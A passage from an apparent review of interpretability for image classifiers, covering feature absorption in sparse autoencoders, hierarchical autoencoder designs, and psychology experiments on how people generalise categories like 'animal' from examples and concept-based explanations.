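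The researchers then studied how autoencoders represent the first letters of words. One feature seemed to detect words that start with "s", but it didn't respond to "short". A separate feature for "short" pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter, so the component had evidently supplied the first-letter information. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds made by others, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones.

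Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. A feature for words starting with "l", for example, may split into one for capital "L" and one for small "l". The table shows how each would affect an "animal" feature.

| Photograph | No splitting or absorption | Splitting | Absorption by "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
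| Dog | "animal" and "dog" | "mammal" | "dog" only |
| Heron | "animal" | "bird" | "animal" |
| Goldfish | "animal" | "fish" | "animal" |

Anyone who finds all the narrower features produced by splitting can combine them, so splitting is mostly harmless. Absorption is more misleading because it leaves a feature that looks like "animal" but doesn't respond to some animals. Dogs make up 118 of ImageNet's 398 animal classes, so an "animal" feature that responded to everything except dogs would cover only about 70% of the classes. Every picture that activated it would still show an animal, so looking at those pictures would not reveal the problem. With fruit, common kinds such as apples and bananas would probably get their own features, leaving a "fruit" feature that might respond mainly to figs and pomegranates.

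Absorption could also mislead researchers about a network's criterion. Suppose a classifier recognises all animals by one shared direction, but the autoencoder has features for dogs, birds and fish that each include this direction. The classifier will then appear to have a separate detector for each kind, and researchers would explain a simple criterion with a long list. They could check for this as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", by removing the shared direction from the "dog" feature and seeing whether the network still labels dogs as animals.

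### Autoencoders designed to keep general features

One remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, which is trained to reconstruct images well at several levels of detail at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the dictionary of features, so that a short first part of it has to reconstruct every image without the rest. This part is too short to include a feature for every kind of animal, so it should favour general features. Later features can add detail, but they can't replace the general ones, because the first part must still reconstruct each image on its own.

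Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the sets of active features instead. During training, their autoencoder reconstructs CLIP's activity for each image from the strongest feature, then from the two strongest, the four strongest and so on, to minimise the total error across these reconstructions. On ImageNet photographs, one version left less than 1% of the variation in CLIP's activity unexplained, with 83% of the features inactive on average. An ordinary autoencoder limited to 64 active features left 17% unexplained.

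Zaigrajew and colleagues support their claim that the features form a hierarchy by showing that reconstructions keep improving as they add features in order of strength, while those of ordinary autoencoders with a fixed limit soon level off. This is weak evidence about broad classes, because an autoencoder could reconstruct a dog from a "dog" feature and then add its colour and pose, improving at every step without using an "animal" feature.

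Another design, the autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), chooses features one at a time using matching pursuit. This procedure selects the feature that best matches the activity, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. Costa and colleagues tested it on artificial data arranged as a tree. Ideally it would pick "animal" first and then pick "dog" from the remainder. But choosing the best match first doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary already contains a "dog" feature that includes the animal direction, the procedure will choose that feature because it matches a photograph of a dog better than "animal" does.

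A hierarchy can also be built into the design. *Digging Deeper* (2026) gives each general feature its own small dictionary of specific features, which can be active only when the general feature is. For example, a "dog" feature listed under "animal" can't be active unless "animal" is too. This guarantees that the two are active together, but not that the general feature means "animal".

### Testing the hierarchies in vision models

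*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of autoencoder on the activity of three vision models, including CLIP. Most of the autoencoders don't mark which features are general and which are specific, so the researchers linked two features when the general one was usually active whenever the specific one was. They measured, among other things, whether the specific feature's images were more alike than the general feature's, and whether the two features' activations rose and fell together.

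Ordinary autoencoders contained many sensible pairs of general and specific features, but nearly all the hierarchies had only two levels. Only the type that Zaigrajew and colleagues use went deeper, with about a third of its linked features at the third level or below. In one example, a general "birds" feature covered various kinds of bird, including chickens, which were divided into roosters, hens and eggs. It also covered angels, which suggests that the feature depends on wings and feathers. Another general feature linked swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These look different, but CLIP learned from captions, and all of them can be called a "pool".

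The other remedies did worse. Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy for CLIP, because features with similar meanings were rarely active together. An autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy, similar to the one in *Digging Deeper*, kept general and specific features active together as intended. But its specific features tended to be more abstract than the general ones above them, or had no clear meaning, so the hierarchy evidently didn't organize features by meaning.

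Grandien and colleagues also found a milder, "soft" form of absorption, in which the general and specific features were both active but the general one tended to weaken as the specific one responded more strongly. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced complete absorption but not soft absorption. The problems were similar in all three vision models, so the researchers attribute them more to how autoencoders are trained than to the models' own activity. They suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

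These tests still can't show whether one feature covers a whole class. If a "birds" feature never responds to penguins, the program won't link the two, and the resulting hierarchy will look orderly even though it omits penguins. A better test would count how often an "animal" feature responds to photographs from each of the 398 animal classes. Researchers could also train a linear classifier to detect animals from the network activity that the autoencoder receives. If the classifier recognised dogs as animals but the feature did not respond to them, the fault would lie with the autoencoder, not the network. Neither the measures used by Grandien and colleagues nor the reconstruction tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues provide this count, so they leave open whether any single feature covers "animal" or "fruit".

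A related problem is that features often respond to only some patches of the object they seem to represent, as Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. Ordinary training treats neighbouring patches as unrelated, so it doesn't favour features that cover the whole object. The researchers added a training term that encourages neighbouring patches to share features, which improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. This term could help a "fur" feature cover a whole bear, but it compares only patches of the same picture, so it doesn't directly encourage the autoencoder to use one feature for both bears and herons.

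### Back to interpreting examples

People usually identify a discovered concept from examples. ACE shows pieces of photographs, and CRAFT shows the crops that contain the most of the concept. Yeh and colleagues show the image patches closest to it, at most one per photograph to keep the set varied. Pach and colleagues used the 16 images that activated a feature most. Mann's question about "animal" therefore applies again to every concept in the explanation.

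Examples seem to work well for narrow concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues showed people six image pieces, five from one ACE concept and one from another, and people found the odd one out 99% of the time. Describing a concept in one word was harder, with an average of 56% of people choosing the most common word or a synonym. A few examples may be enough to show fur, even if they are not enough to show "animal". If a network recognises animals by fur, feathers and scales, finding these concepts lets an explanation show each one separately, which is easier than showing "animal" all at once.

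The advantage disappears if the network uses one abstract feature for all animals. Sixteen images can show only a few of the 398 classes, and the strongest responses may all come from one kind of animal. If they are all koalas, people will call the feature "koala" and not learn that it also responds to herons. Soft absorption could make the top images even less typical, because a strong specific feature weakens the general one. The images that activate "animal" most may then be those that no specific feature fits well.

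Top examples also can't show where a feature fails to respond, which is why Chanin and colleagues criticise the common practice of studying only the strongest examples. A more informative display would include weaker responses and images that should activate the feature but don't, such as the missing dogs. These would serve much like the criticisms that MMD-critic adds to its prototypes.

Words can replace some of the images. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each feature's direction with CLIP's representations of words, and identified over 120 concepts this way among several thousand features. One of them, "smile", responded to both pictures and captions of smiling people. But a name can mislead readers about what a feature covers, since a feature could match the word "animal" closely and still miss every dog. Even if the feature covered every animal, telling someone that a classifier labels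 pictures "animal" because its "animal" feature is active would not help them predict how it would label a fur coat or a sea anemone.

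## Studies of what people learn from examples and from concepts

On Mann's account, an explanation succeeds only if people who have seen it can judge how the classifier will label new images. Psychologists have long studied a similar task, in which someone sees a few things with an unfamiliar name and must work out what else the name applies to. Their experiments suggest how people might generalise from six photographs labelled "fruit". Researchers have run fewer experiments in which people predict what a classifier will do.

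### Learning a word from one picture or three

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, asked 22 students to help a puppet that spoke another language. The students saw one or three photographs of things the puppet called by a name such as "fep", then picked the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The animal examples were one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three kinds of dog, or a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig. The vegetable and vehicle examples followed the same pattern, starting from a green pepper and a yellow truck. The table shows the average percentage of matching photographs that the students picked.

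| Examples | Same basic-level class, such as other dogs | Same broad class, such as other animals |
|---|---|---|
| One | 76 | 9 |
| Three of one narrow kind | 16 | 1 |
| Three from one basic-level class | 91 | 4 |
| Three from one broad class | 91 | 87 |

After seeing one Dalmatian, students mostly took the word to mean "dog". Seeing two more Dalmatians made them much less willing to include other dogs, although nothing they saw ruled other dogs out. Seeing a toucan and a pig instead led them to interpret the word more broadly. The animals they could choose from included a bee and a seal, which look little like any of the three examples. Students almost never picked anything from a different broad class.

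This is good evidence against the simplest version of Mann's conjecture, that a few examples can't convey a class whose members look very different. But the students already knew what animals were and only had to realise that the word meant "animal". The choices also didn't include hard cases such as corals or fur coats.

### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum explain these results with Bayes' rule, which says how much to believe each possible meaning after seeing the examples. The belief is proportional to how plausible the meaning was beforehand, multiplied by how probable the examples would be if it were correct. If a meaning covers N things and someone picks n examples from them at random, the probability of getting exactly those examples is:

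p(examples | meaning) = (1/N)ⁿ

If any example falls outside the meaning, the probability is zero. The size principle, as Xu and Tenenbaum call it, favours the smallest meaning that covers all the examples, and does so more strongly as the examples accumulate.

Suppose a learner at first considers five meanings equally plausible. The second column shows how many pictures each meaning covers, and the other columns show the learner's belief in each meaning after each of three different sets of examples.

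| Possible meaning | Pictures | Three Dalmatians | Dalmatian, pig, cow | Dalmatian, toucan, pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | 100 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Mammals | 500 | under 0.1% | 88.9% | 0 |
| Animals | 1,000 | under 0.1% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Anything pictured | 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the toucan rules out the first three meanings. The examples have a probability of one in a billion if the word means "animals" and one in a trillion if it means "anything pictured", so the learner is almost certain that it means "animals". With the toucan alone, "animals" would be only ten times as likely as "anything pictured".

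The calculation depends on which meanings the learner considers. "Dalmatians, toucans and pigs" might cover 30 pictures, which would make the last set of examples about 37,000 times as probable as "animals" does. People reject this meaning only because it seems an unlikely meaning for a word. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who found every possible set equally plausible would always conclude that the word covered only the examples. In their model, the plausible meanings come from the students' ratings of how similar the pictured things are.

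People can learn from varied examples that a class is broad, but they will choose a class they already know. If the examples show a deer, a heron and a frog, all on grass, people will probably conclude that the classifier detects animals, even if it responds to the grass.

The size principle also assumes that the examples were picked at random, which explanation methods rarely do. Suppose half the images that activate an unnamed feature show mammals and half show other animals, but the six that activate it most strongly all show mammals. A viewer who took these six for a random sample would find them 64 times (2⁶) as probable under "mammals" as under "animals", and would probably settle on the narrower class. If the program picked the images with the strongest responses, they are much weaker evidence that the feature does not respond to birds, so viewers need to know how the program chose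 them.

Later experiments have questioned how reliably people narrow a meaning after seeing similar examples. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that people did so only when they saw the examples at the same time, even with six examples instead of three. Lewis and Frank (2018) concluded that timing made little difference but that the order of the trials mattered. Among theories of learning, the size principle predicts that more examples narrow the class. But according to *Is Generalization General?*, an older model in which people compare new things with remembered examples predicts that more examples widen it, because a new thing then has more examples to resemble.

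These disputes mostly concern narrow classes, which are in one respect harder to convey through examples than broad ones. Jenkins and colleagues (2015) observe that no number of Labradors can rule out the possibility that a word means "dog", because the other dogs may not have appeared yet. But a single example can rule out a meaning that is too narrow. One toucan, for instance, shows that a label covers more than mammals.

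### The examples people choose for teaching

People seem to know that variety is informative. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to imagine teaching trainees to recognise three species of alien. The members of each species formed a series that changed gradually from one creature into another. When people could show only one picture, they chose the middle of the series most often, but only 26% of the time, and their choices overall were no closer to the middle than random ones. With two pictures, they most often chose the two ends, and with three, they most often chose both ends and the middle.

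Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with those of programs that used network activity to measure similarity. One program picked the individually most typical pictures, and another picked the pictures that differed most from each other. A third picked the set that left every member of the species as close as possible to at least one chosen picture. The third rule, alone or combined with a preference for variety, matched people's choices best. It resembles the covering methods used to select prototypes, which suggests that those methods choose roughly what a human teacher would.

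However, nobody had to learn from the chosen pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that they were the best ones. The species also varied along only one dimension. Three pictures can show the two extremes and the middle of such a range, but animals differ in body plan, covering, size and many other ways, so they have no single pair of extremes to show.

### Teaching mixed classes of rock

Experiments with rocks come closer to the problem of a broad class that looks disorganised. Geologists classify rocks as igneous, metamorphic or sedimentary by how they formed. Granite and rhyolite are both igneous because they formed from molten rock, but granite cooled slowly underground and has coarse grains, while rhyolite cooled quickly at the surface and has fine grains. Like the botanical definition of fruit, these definitions refer to something a photograph doesn't show directly.

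In *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* (2017), the psychologist Robert Nosofsky and colleagues mapped rocks by how similar they look and found the three classes of rock scattered across the map. They then taught people either compact or dispersed versions of the classes. According to Nosofsky, Slaughter and McDaniel's *Learning hierarchically organized science categories* (2019), each class contained three subtypes. In the compact version, the subtypes within a class looked alike and differed from the other classes. In the dispersed version, they looked different from each other, and each resembled subtypes of the other two classes.

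One group learned only the three broad names, while another learned the subtypes at the same time. The first group did better on the compact classes, and the second did better on the dispersed ones. This supports dividing a class into groups when its members have little in common, and keeping it whole when they share a visible feature. An experiment on snakes by Noh and colleagues also supports the second point. Venomous snakes tend to have arrow-shaped heads, and people learned to recognise them better when they didn't also have to learn the species.

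The advantage of learning subtypes is not certain for dispersed classes, because people who learned them answered by choosing a combined name, such as "igneous-granite". Someone who recognised granite but had forgotten that it was igneous would still have got credit for the broad class. Miyatsu and colleagues later used a more representative selection of rocks and tested the broad names separately, and people who had learned only the broad names did better. In one of their experiments, though, people who learned the subtypes could give the right broad name for a subtype only 76% of the time, so they may have recognised many rocks without knowing their broad class.

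In a 2019 study, Nosofsky and colleagues had people give the broad name first and then the subtype, with feedback on both. Each person learned 15 of the 30 subtypes. These people identified the broad classes no better or worse than those who had learned only the broad names, but they knew far more about which subtypes belonged to which class.

The number and range of examples also matter. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, in *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, compared four ways of choosing rocks for people to learn from. People classified new rocks better after seeing a wide range of examples from each class than after concentrating on a small set. This would be expected if a mixed class needs more than a few examples. The researchers also suspected that their map of rock features underestimated how similar rocks of the same class are. If distances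 in a network's activity have the same flaw, a program that uses them to choose prototypes may select more images than people need.

"Animal" is less dispersed than these rocks. Starfish and herons look very different, but few animals look like furniture or vehicles. Fruit is closer to the rocks, because cucumbers and tomatoes can look more like vegetables than like bananas. However, all these learners were trying to learn the correct class, and learning to recognise every igneous rock does not teach someone how a classifier recognises them.

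### Predicting a classifier from chosen examples

Bayesian teaching applies the same kind of reasoning to explanations. It begins with a simulated learner and chooses the examples most likely to lead that learner to the right conclusion. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general rule:

P(show x) = P(learner concludes Θ from x) × P(x) / Σ [P(learner concludes Θ from x′) × P(x′)]

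Here x is a possible explanation, such as a set of three images, and Θ is what the learner should conclude. P(x) is a preference set in advance, for instance for shorter explanations, and the sum covers every possible explanation x′. If Θ is "the label means animal" and the only options are the three sets in the earlier table, a teacher with no advance preference among them would choose the Dalmatian, toucan and pig about 90% of the time. A teacher who always picked the best set would choose them every time. The choice is only as good as the simulated learner, whose possible conclusions here don't include grass.

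The largest test of the method with people is *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021). In it, 631 people predicted how a "robot", a ResNet-50 with a modified last layer, would classify photographs. Each of the 150 trials showed one photograph and offered two classes, such as "barn" and "flagpole". Some people also saw two example photographs of each class, saliency maps, or both. The network had misclassified 100 of the 150 photographs, so anyone who always expected the correct label would be right only a third of the time.

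| | No explanation | Chosen examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly predicted that the network would choose the same label they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. It was strongest for familiar classes, where people found the right answer easy and assumed that the network would get it right too. Seeing an explanation made people more willing to expect mistakes, including some that the network didn't make.

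The examples improved people's predictions less than the saliency maps did. Across all versions of the experiment, people who saw examples predicted no better overall than people who didn't. Well-chosen examples did better than randomly chosen ones, but only for photographs that the network classified correctly. Examples helped most with unfamiliar classes, such as similar breeds of terrier, where they taught people what the classes looked like. The maps helped people predict the network's mistakes, perhaps because they sometimes marked areas that had nothing to do with either class.

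This makes examples look unpromising for "animal" and "fruit", which are very familiar classes. A viewer who sees a strawberry and a banana learns nothing new about fruit, and may still assume that the network recognises it as people do. This happens because the viewer already knows the class, so it would apply to "apple" as much as to "fruit".

Belief projection also makes explanations hard to test. A detector like Jérémie and Perrinet's labels 97% of photographs correctly, so people could predict nearly all its answers by saying whether they see an animal. If the figures in the table applied to a network that was wrong about only 3% of photographs, people would predict fewer of its answers with an explanation (78%) than without one (84%). The explanation would improve predictions overall only if the network were wrong about more than roughly 36% of photographs. A useful test must therefore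 include many images that people and the network label differently, and report the results for those images separately.

Yang and colleagues' program also explained single decisions, choosing examples to help people predict the label of one photograph. It would have chosen different examples for another photograph. Yang, Folke and Shafto describe an earlier version for whole classes, which picks the three images of each class that best help a simulated learner estimate the classifier's average activity for that class. Three images might be enough for terriers, but for "animal" they could give a good estimate of the average without showing the range of animals the class includes.

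### Comparing concepts with examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared explanations based on examples with explanations based on concepts, using a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and bathrooms. They recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups got explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, each with a positive or negative weight for every class. For each of ten photographs, people ticked the concepts they could see, and a program added up the weights to give a score for each of four possible scenes. The fourth group saw ten example photographs that the network had put in a class. Everyone then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted.

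| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct prediction | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Both kinds of explanation probably helped, because people scored above the 25% expected from guessing. However, the experiment had no group without an explanation, and people may have done well just by recognising a bathroom. Concepts had an advantage of at most five percentage points, which is small given that individual scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

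The groups' scores aren't fully comparable. For the concept groups, the researchers counted the scene that scored highest from people's ticks as their answer, so the figures show how well people could apply the explanation, not necessarily what they learned from it. The researchers also used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the network's answer, so people who recognized every concept correctly would have scored 100%. All the errors came from concepts that people missed or wrongly thought they saw.

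Such concepts are also hard for networks to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored ease of detection, and the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

The effect of missed concepts depends on the classifier's rule. Suppose people notice each concept that is present 72% of the time, as in the group with eight concepts, and never tick one that is absent. If the rule for "animal" is any three of eight features and a photograph shows exactly three, people will notice all three only 37% of the time. If it shows five, they will notice at least three 86% of the time. The rule would work well for typical animals, which have many of the features, but badly for a jellyfish or a sea cucumber, which have few. Both percentages would be higher if people find fur easier to spot than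 some of the household objects in this experiment, as they may.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of what people said they wanted. When people could trade simplicity against accuracy, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with eight, but took more than twice as long. A list of ImageNet's 398 animal classes is far over the limit, but familiar names may be easier to use than 40 visual features.

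### What people prefer

People's preferences are a poor guide to which type of explanation works best. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred examples to highlighted images, and another in which people preferred concepts to both. But in their own experiment, concepts and examples led to nearly the same accuracy.

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 people without technical training about a wider range of explanations. They made cards showing 12 kinds of information about a system, including typical examples, similar examples, examples that would get a different answer, important features and decision rules. Participants selected and sorted the cards for four tasks in health, safety, finance and education, and used them to design explanations.

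The cards let people combine several kinds of explanation, such as a written rule and examples of each feature, which would suit a broad class. Participants judged mock-ups, though, so the study can show what people want to know but not whether they could predict a classifier's answers from that information.

### Separating the breadth of a class from the classifier's rule

None of these experiments with classifiers compared broad classes with narrow ones. Yang and colleagues used ImageNet's narrow labels, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used scenes without varying how mixed they were. Xu and Tenenbaum did vary breadth, but the students were learning a word, and the correct answer was a class they already knew. The results therefore can't show whether people need more examples to predict "animal" than "Dalmatian", or whether concepts help more with one than the other.

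If people predicted an ordinary network's "animal" label less accurately than its "Dalmatian" label, the cause could be the variety of the animals or a more complicated rule inside the network. Researchers could separate these causes by training networks on rules they had chosen. One network might learn to label varied animals by a single mark that appears in every picture, and another by a different mark for each kind of animal. Two more could learn the same kinds of rule for Dalmatians, with different marks for different poses in the second. If variety is the obstacle, people should do worse with animals than with Dalmatians even when there is only one mark. If the complexity of the rule is the obstacle, they should do about equally well with both classes when there is one mark, and worse with both when there are several.

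For each network, one group of people would need to see examples, another a list of the marks, and a third no explanation. The test would have to include pictures of animals without the marks and pictures with the marks but no animals, because people who relied on knowing what an animal looks like would get these wrong.
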